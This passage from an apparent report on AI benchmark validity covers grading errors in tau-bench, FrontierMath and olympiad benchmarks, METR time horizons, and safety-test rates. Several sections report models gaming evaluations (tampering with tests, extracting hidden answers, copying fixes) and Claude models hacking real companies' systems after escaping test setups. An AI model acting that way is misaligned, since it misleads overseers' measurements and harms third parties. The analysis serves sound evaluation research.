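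Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the removed tasks must have averaged 1.6%. Removing half the tasks nearly doubles the score when agents almost never pass that half, whatever the reason for the failures. The 40.0% therefore doesn't show how agents would do on the removed tasks if someone repaired them. If agents then averaged 20% on the repaired tasks, the average for the whole benchmark would be 30%.

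The number of flawed tasks is better supported. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams agreed about 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas they would have agreed about roughly 25 if they had flagged tasks at random. They disagreed about the other nine, which shows that calling a task flawed is partly a matter of judgement.

The transcripts also showed something that a correctly graded pass rate would have missed. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed fourfold in how often they gave in to customers, and the 13 tasks behind that gap were all among the 25 sound ones. Kirgis and colleagues counted a violation only if the policy clearly ruled out the request, the customer pressed for it anyway and the agent gave in. A cancellation made by mistake, without any pressure, didn't count. Because a pass rate counts every failure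 the same, an airline would also need to measure how often customers persuade the agent to break policy.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them.

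The final figure was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) confirms that the version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An earlier correction to a public sample problem shows how such an error affects marking. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but a mistake in the statement made it different from the one its author had intended.

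Scores rose for every model after the correction, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For example, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article that draws partly on secondary leaderboards.

The corrections probably don't explain that whole jump. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so a score of 35.4% means 17 passes. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 of those problems at first and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen to 29 out of 41, or 71%. Luck on the new run or a change of settings probably contributed.

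Still, one would expect a general rise in scores on this benchmark. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Digital Applied puts the chance of guessing one at under 1%. Few wrong answers can pass unless a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Most of the marking errors must therefore have been correct answers that the software rejected, and fixing those raises scores.

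### When marking errors change the ranking

*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares two graders on the same answers to olympiad problems in science and mathematics, each of which includes several images. One grader follows fixed matching rules. It accepts a formula if at least 75% of the characters match the reference answer in the same order. The other grader is a language model that checks both the conclusion and the reasoning.

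The researchers sampled 100 answers from a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 from a very small one, InternVL3.5-1B, on which the matching rules and the language-model grader disagreed. Two people then looked for the cause of each disagreement. Gemini had usually reasoned correctly but written its answer in a form that the rules failed to match. The small model had often reasoned badly and still named the right option. The rules gave strong models lower scores and weak models higher scores than the language-model grader did, but ranked the models in mostly the same order.

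Whether the small model was overrated depends on what the test is for. If only final answers matter, a correct option should earn its point however the model reached it. But the matching rules can pass answers that are plainly wrong. The answer to one problem about a rolling ring is x = R(θ + sin θ), and Gemini gave x = R(θ − sin θ). The formulas differ in one character out of 11, so the 75% rule counts them as a match.

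A simple formula explains why marking errors can distort scores so much and still leave the order intact. Let a be the share of items that a model really gets right, e the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − e − f).

If a grader marks 20% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, a model that gets 20% of the questions right scores 24%, and one that gets 90% right scores 73%. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 49. The better model still scores higher, as long as both error rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%.

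A grader can easily put models in the wrong order if its errors depend heavily on which model it is marking. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI graders' marks for five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. The graders were Omni-Judge, which was the benchmark's original grader, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini did the marking. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about four points higher.

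To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Fourteen of these exposed errors in the benchmark. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. Sometimes the expressions differed only in whether a fraction was simplified. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge, but only indirect evidence about Gemini's ranking, because GPT-5's score hardly depended on the grader.

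One of the 14 errors shows how a weaker grader can be right by accident. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1. But 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference answer and marked the rule wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right.

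### Reading only the failures

A reviewer who reads only failures can raise a score but can't lower it. In their rubric, Kirgis and colleagues told their AI reviewers to stop at once unless the run had failed. The CORE-Bench team also concentrated on unsolved tasks, so its 95% score for Opus 4.5 relies on the automatic marks for the passes. Kirgis and colleagues mention an agent that "reproduced" a figure from a paper by reading text files instead of running the paper's code. If three of Opus 4.5's passes were like that, and the team chose not to count them, the model's score would be 39 out of 44, or 89%.

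Undeserved passes can be common. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An agent that does nothing can pass when company policy forbids what the customer wants, because the database should then stay unchanged. Such an agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^5 would also be 38%. If the same weakness was present when Kirgis and colleagues ran the airline test, an agent that did nothing would have beaten the 20.8% average of their 13 agents.

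Real agents may still have earned their passes on those tasks. An agent that looks up the policy and politely refuses has done its job. But an agent that crashes gets the same mark, and anyone who audits only the failures will review neither.

Choosing which tasks to examine by their pass rates causes a different bias, even if every pass is genuine. Suppose a benchmark has 50 sound tasks. Agents pass 20 hard tasks 2% of the time and the other 30 tasks 50% of the time, for an average of 30.8%. A reviewer examines only the hard tasks and wrongly removes ten of them as broken, which raises the average to 38%. Mistakes confined to hard tasks always raise the score, because they remove only tasks with below-average pass rates. If the reviewer had examined all 50 and wrongly removed half of each kind, the mistakes would have cancelled out and the average would have stayed at 30.8%.

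The agreement with Amazon's list makes it unlikely that Kirgis and colleagues rejected many sound tasks, but any they did reject were probably ones that agents failed. Their other clue, that stronger agents did worse than weaker ones on a task, is a better sign of a flaw. Real difficulty should lower weak agents' scores at least as much as strong agents' scores, whereas a wrong answer key penalizes the agents that find the right answer. But dropping such tasks widens the strong agents' lead, so an evaluator can't use a clearer ranking as proof that the audit worked.

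Epoch made another kind of one-sided check in January 2026, five months before the full correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one problem had a faulty statement. Epoch reran the corrected problem only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, so only those models could gain from the correction. Two settings of GPT-5.2 solved it and gained about two points each. Leaving out the weaker models probably made little difference, since most of the stronger ones failed the problem.

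### An audit that can lower a score

In a symmetrical audit, reviewers read randomly chosen passes as well as failures from every model in the comparison. They apply the same written standard to every output, ideally without seeing the original mark or the model's name.

Take a model with 450 passes and 50 failures. Suppose reviewers read all the failures and 100 randomly chosen passes, and find that ten of the failures were correct answers and four of the 100 passes were undeserved. The corrected score is

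0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 88.4%.

If they had read only the failures, they would have reported 92%. At an error rate of 4%, the 450 passes contain about 18 marking errors, more than the ten among the failures. A small error rate among the passes matters more when a model's score is higher. The sample of passes adds a standard error of up to 1.8 points, which reading more passes would reduce.

When reviewers find a fault in one item, they need to correct it for every model that attempted the item and check that the correction doesn't create the opposite error. If the CORE-Bench team widens a range that was too narrow, for instance, some wrong answers may fall inside it.

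Repairing a flawed task is better than dropping it, because the benchmark then still covers the same kinds of work. Epoch AI repaired 135 FrontierMath problems and dropped 12, so dropping problems can explain only a small part of the rise in its scores, although Tier 4 lost seven of its 50 problems. When an item can't be repaired, reviewers should decide whether to drop it without knowing how often models passed it, and publish the score with and without it. Leaving out items at random makes a score less precise but doesn't push it up or down. When technical errors kept interrupting FrontierMath runs of the model DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, Epoch drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried those until they finished.

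Reviewers make mistakes too, so at least two should judge the same cases independently and report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. He chose the papers for their prominence and relevance, so the share may differ across the field. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check a balanced set of flagged and unflagged cases not used to write the rubric. This is especially important when the reviewers are AI models.

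Ballon and colleagues came close to this standard with their benchmark. Before they compared graders, a mathematician reviewed all 4,428 original problems twice, regardless of how models had scored on them. The team edited 647 and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of the faults had made good responses fail. One problem asked for the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 asked to see the figure, and the grader marked its response wrong. Another fault led to a meaningless pass. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared nowhere in a certain contest's question papers, and GPT-5 gave the right number without being able to see the papers.

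### Would better design make reading unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building benchmarks properly doesn't remove the need to read transcripts, because designers can't foresee everything a capable agent will do, especially on long tasks.

The objection is partly right, because simple precautions would have prevented several of the faults described here. A minimum tolerance would have stopped CORE-Bench's grader from rejecting answers for differences many decimal places out. Testing *τ-bench* before its release with an agent that does nothing would have exposed the tasks such an agent can pass, without anyone reading a transcript. But no design precaution could have kept a dataset's web address working.

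Even careful experts miss errors. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, far below the 42% that Epoch later found. The mathematician who read Ballon and colleagues' problems twice still missed the errors that surfaced in 14 of the 100 disagreements. Three of those were ambiguities that became apparent only when someone tried to solve the problem. A strong model's attempt can therefore test an item in a way its designers couldn't, which is a reason to read such attempts as soon as they are available.

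Benchmark design can do the most to prevent grading errors when a computer can check the entire answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and are written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The checker won't reject a valid proof because of its wording or accept a proof with a gap. People still have to check that each Lean statement expresses the intended problem, since a model could otherwise get credit for proving something easier. But they can check the 68 statements once instead of reading every run.

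An airline agent's work is harder to check this way, because the outcome depends on a conversation. The customer in *τ-bench* is another language model. Caban cites an experiment on the benchmark's retail tasks in which changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to nine points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator would have to read the conversation to learn whether the agent failed or the simulated customer asked for the wrong flight.

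## How should runs be scored when the model breaks the rules of the test?

A corrected answer key settles how to mark an honest attempt, but not a run in which the model breaks the rules, such as by tampering with the tests. Reviewers can agree about what the model did and still disagree about whether to count the run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Usually there are too few such runs for the choice to matter much. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11 hours under one policy and more than 270 hours under another.

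### A score in hours

The hours describe how long a task the model can do, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours.

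A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much like the Rosetta Stone curve but with the length of the task in place of a benchmark's difficulty:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

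Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.52. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5.4 will succeed on 79% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 30-hour tasks.

METR says the horizon is not the time a model can work on its own, as readers often assume, because models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may also pass some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

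### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. Metavert cites a later fit of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

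METR updated its tests again in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

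The growth rate is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged.

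But equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of those, so it estimated the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 61 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*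 (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability.

### One model, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem. METR detected a higher rate of rule-breaking than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
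|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 129 days, that is about 19 months of progress.

Each scoring policy measures something different. Suppose a model attempts a 30-hour task six times, passing honestly once, failing honestly once and breaking the rules four times. Counting the four rule-breaking runs as failures gives a success rate of 1/6, or 17%, which is how often the model delivers a solution within the rules. Counting them as successes gives 5/6, or 83%, which is how often it gets past the grader by any means. Leaving them out gives 1/2, or 50%, which is how often it succeeds when it keeps to the rules.

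Most readers, though, want to know how often the model would succeed if it couldn't break the rules. The four rule-breaking runs don't show this. The model might have solved the task honestly in all of them or in none, so its success rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, even before allowing for chance. Similarly, METR's figures of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours are rough limits on what Sol could do honestly, and they assume that reviewers caught every rule-breaking run. Any they missed would have raised even the 11.3-hour figure.

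Leaving out rule-breaking runs gives an accurate score only if those runs would otherwise have gone like the rest. That is doubtful if a model looks for shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, because most of those runs would then have been failures. But if a model takes shortcuts out of habit, including on tasks it could solve, counting its rule-breaking runs as failures understates its ability.

Leaving runs out also discards a lot of evidence. With one pass in two runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends from 1% to 99%. If a model breaks the rules in all six runs, the task disappears from the analysis, as happened with several of Sol's most informative long tasks. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly passes, and there were few long tasks to begin with. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time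 work, and the curve reaches it only by extrapolation.

Counting the runs as successes has a similar effect, because failures that would have lowered the curve become passes. Ten tasks make up 4.4% of the suite, so rescoring all their runs can't change an average pass rate by more than 4.4 points. But if they are the ten longest tasks, the same rescoring could make the horizon several times longer.

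### METR's appeal to other evidence

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

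The trend is a good reason to doubt the highest figure, 270 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and seven months of growth at one doubling every 129 days gives about 15 hours. The same growth rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 gives about 24 hours. The 270-hour figure is at least eleven times what the trend predicts. The 71-hour figure is only three to five times the prediction, which is within the range of error for measurements this noisy. The trend therefore can't show whether 11 or 71 hours is closer to the truth.

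The other benchmarks may have the same flaw, since a model that exploits one test will probably exploit others. This weakens METR's argument less than it might appear, because undetected rule-breaking usually raises a score and METR was arguing that Sol was *not* far ahead. If Sol's scores were unremarkable despite being too high, its real ability was even lower.

This defence fails if the other models' scores were even more inflated. Suppose Sol and a rival both score 80%, but 5 of Sol's points and 15 of the rival's came from rule-breaking. Without those points, Sol scores 75% and the rival 65%. Other models certainly try to break the rules too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, Sol in 12.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview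 in 7.8%. These rates don't show how many points each model gained, but they give no reason to assume only Sol's scores were suspect.

A benchmark near its ceiling is also poor evidence against a large jump. If the best existing models score 95%, a new model with 97% could be slightly or vastly better. OpenAI also chose which scores to share, and it had an interest in the verdict. METR says that OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication but that the review didn't change the post's conclusions.

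A more basic problem with appealing to the trend is that evaluators test new models partly to find out whether progress has departed from it, and they can't find that out if they dismiss every surprising result for being off the trend. Trend-based forecasts had already proved too low that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast looked much too conservative.

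In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave another reason to doubt that the old pace still held. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Time horizons may not have sped up by the same factor, but if they had, the trend from Opus 4.5 would have reached about 43 hours by June 2026. A result of 71 hours would then have been unsurprising, while 270 hours would still have been about six times the trend value.

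Later evidence from ordinary work supports METR's verdict on automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, four months after METR tested Sol, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Real research is messier than METR's tasks, so these figures don't show which of Sol's horizons was right, but they make it very unlikely that Sol could have taken over OpenAI's research in June.

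METR's argument was therefore a good reason to reject an extreme conclusion, but it couldn't replace a measurement. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR did some of this in January, when it changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. Rewriting the instructions might also help, since METR thinks their exact wording influences how often models break the rules. But these fixes would take extra time, and an ordinary evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks.

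### When a smaller effect changes the order

METR added GPT-5.4 to its page on 10 April 2026. METR's standard policy gives the model a horizon of 5.7 hours, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8 hours. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that counting the rule-breaking runs as successes would raise the horizon to about 13 hours. The article is AI-generated and credits the 13-hour figure to an unnamed observer, so that figure is much weaker evidence than METR's own figures for Sol.

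If the 13-hour figure is right, the policy changes GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3 rather than 24. That still moves it from well behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead, but the two models' intervals overlap too much to be confident in either order.

GPT-5.4 broke the rules slightly more often than Sol in the UK institute's tests, yet the scoring policy mattered far more for Sol on METR's suite. The tests differ, but this fits the earlier point that a horizon depends heavily on which tasks a model exploits, not just how many. Long tasks are especially vulnerable to rule-breaking. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If agents seemed to pass half of those tasks, their legitimate pass rate would be at most 42%.

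### CAISI's count

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, searched its old transcripts for similar behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task. AI reviewers flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each success that CAISI reported:

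| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Produced the required effect without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman describe these rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Counting the confirmed runs as failures would lower the average pass rate by the same amount, which is less than half a point on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified but almost five points on CVE-Bench.

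Models differ in ways the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI examined one run by each of five models on 498 tasks. All five cases of passing the tests without a general fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and both cases of looking up later code came from its o3. Counting these cases as failures would lower o4-mini's score by 1 percentage point and o3's by 0.4, while the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 would not change.

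On CVE-Bench, the cases clustered by task instead, with several models finding the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. It therefore probably makes sense to repair those tasks before drawing conclusions about any model's character. A later version of the benchmark closes several loopholes.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model guessed at answers at least once, and no guess was right. Failed attempts score zero, so they don't inflate a model's score under ordinary marking. But an evaluator who leaves out every run with an attempt would remove these failures too, and so raise the score. If a model has ten honest passes, ten honest failures and five failed attempts to cheat, its pass rate is 40% with the attempts included and 50% without them.

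Closing a loophole and rerunning the test is more thorough than rescoring, which corrects only the cases reviewers find. NIST cites an experiment in which Scale AI blocked models' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop could reflect the loss of legitimate information, but it is much larger than the drop that rescoring CAISI's confirmed cases would cause on most of its benchmarks.

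CAISI's models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem may be shrinking for some of their successors. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the start-up Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1%. Several other developers' models did so more than 10% of the time. The test has only 25 scenarios, so it may not predict behaviour on METR's long tasks.

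A lower detected rate could also mean that models hide the behaviour better. METR raised that worry about future models in its report on Sol. According to CyberScoop, the UK institute found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

### Is a win a win?

There is a serious case for counting rule-breaking runs as successes. An employer wants a program that works, and an attacker wants a server to go down, whether or not the model used the method the test designer intended. Finding a loophole can also take skill. Some of Sol's runs exploited the test software itself, and METR's suite partly tests cybersecurity. Scoring such runs as zero could make a dangerous model look harmless.

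But most of these wins depend on something that exists only in the test. Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and o3 found a fix somebody else had already written. A firm with a new bug has no stored answer to extract or later version to copy. A coding model that passes the tests by disabling a check in the program doesn't help the firm either, because the bug is still there and the program has lost a check.

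A run that breaks the rules is best judged by whether its method would work where someone intends to apply the score. Some shortcuts would work there. On one CVE-Bench task, a model was supposed to use a particular security flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it overloaded the server instead. That is a real attack for a company worried about downtime, but it doesn't show that the model can exploit the flaw. An evaluator can record the run as a success at causing downtime and a failure at exploiting the flaw.

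The purpose of the evaluation also affects which mistake is worse. A firm deciding how much work to hand over should use Sol's 11.3 hours, because a solution that breaks the rules is no use to it. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs to consider the higher figures too, since 11.3 hours could be far below what the model can do. METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much the result depended on the scoring policy. Publishing the number of honest passes, honest failures and rule-breaking runs for each task would also let readers apply whichever policy suits their question.

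This only works if the rules are clear. CAISI's definition of cheating doesn't require the model to break a stated rule. When CAISI collected its SWE-bench Verified runs, it allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. Using that access to read the finished fix defeated the purpose of the test, but human programmers often look things up online. Metavert also mentions agents that lost credit for aiming at a score threshold given in their instructions. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating in the prompt what is forbidden, and agreeing for each benchmark which tools and information agents may use. When a model breaks an explicit rule, evaluators learn about its conduct as well as its score, but unexpected use of a permitted tool may show only that the test needs fixing.

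## What do serious incidents show about safety tests that reported low rates?

Developers test models' behavior as well as their skill, and usually report behavior as a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model does something harmful. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems, and Anthropic's safety tests had given no warning of anything so serious. To judge whether such incidents contradict the tests, a reader needs to know how many runs the tests included and which situations they covered.

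### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs. The chance that it never does so in 5,000 test runs is (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000, or about 95%. Over ten million uses, it should do so about 100 times. A test with no failures and about 100 later incidents are both likely at the same rate, so neither is evidence against the other.

If a developer runs a safety test 5,000 times and sees no incidents, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.06%. A rate just under that limit could still produce nearly 6,000 incidents in ten million uses. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, the developer would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

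*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from a small test. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but every prompt has an elicitation probability, the share of answers that would be harmful if the model answered that prompt many times. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The more prompts people send, the more likely it is that one has a much higher elicitation probability than any in the test.

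The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants. They estimated both from the ten riskiest prompts in a test and used the formula to predict what a much larger set of prompts would contain.

In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, which are probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A tester who ran the first 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

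Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, some of which used only 100 test prompts, the share was 72%. The average error was still about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding on a release. The method underestimated the true figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

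A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still settle some decisions. If a developer would tolerate one incident in a billion uses and the forecast is one in 10,000, the risk is too high even if the true rate is a tenth of the forecast. But the forecasts assume that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues varied how many prompts the model received, but did not include attackers who adapt to its answers or users who find new uses for it.

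Later methods reduce the number of runs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reduces the weight of each harmful answer by how much likelier the alteration made it. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the runs at each stage reaches the next, the fifth stage has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

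### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and, after release, compared those counts with real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

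Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because the 20 kinds differ widely in frequency, so any forecaster who knows which are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. A stricter test is to compare the predictions with the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate on average. They did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were more accurate on eight.

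The largest prediction error involved the model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to fixable differences between the replay software and the real product.

Even tests with more realistic prompts can miss rare failures because they sample too few conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

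### Seven runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in six of those runs.

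In August the company found a seventh run, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The company already knew about all four before the large search, although The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, suggests that the search discovered them.

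In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In one run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon a task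 that had become impossible before it entered a third party's machine.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks strangers. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model wasn't told to hack anything and had no internet access, so including them lowers the rate without showing that the model is any safer. The most informative rate would cover only hacking exercises in which the model accidentally had internet access and couldn't reach its target, but nobody has reported how many there were.

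### What the audits had missed

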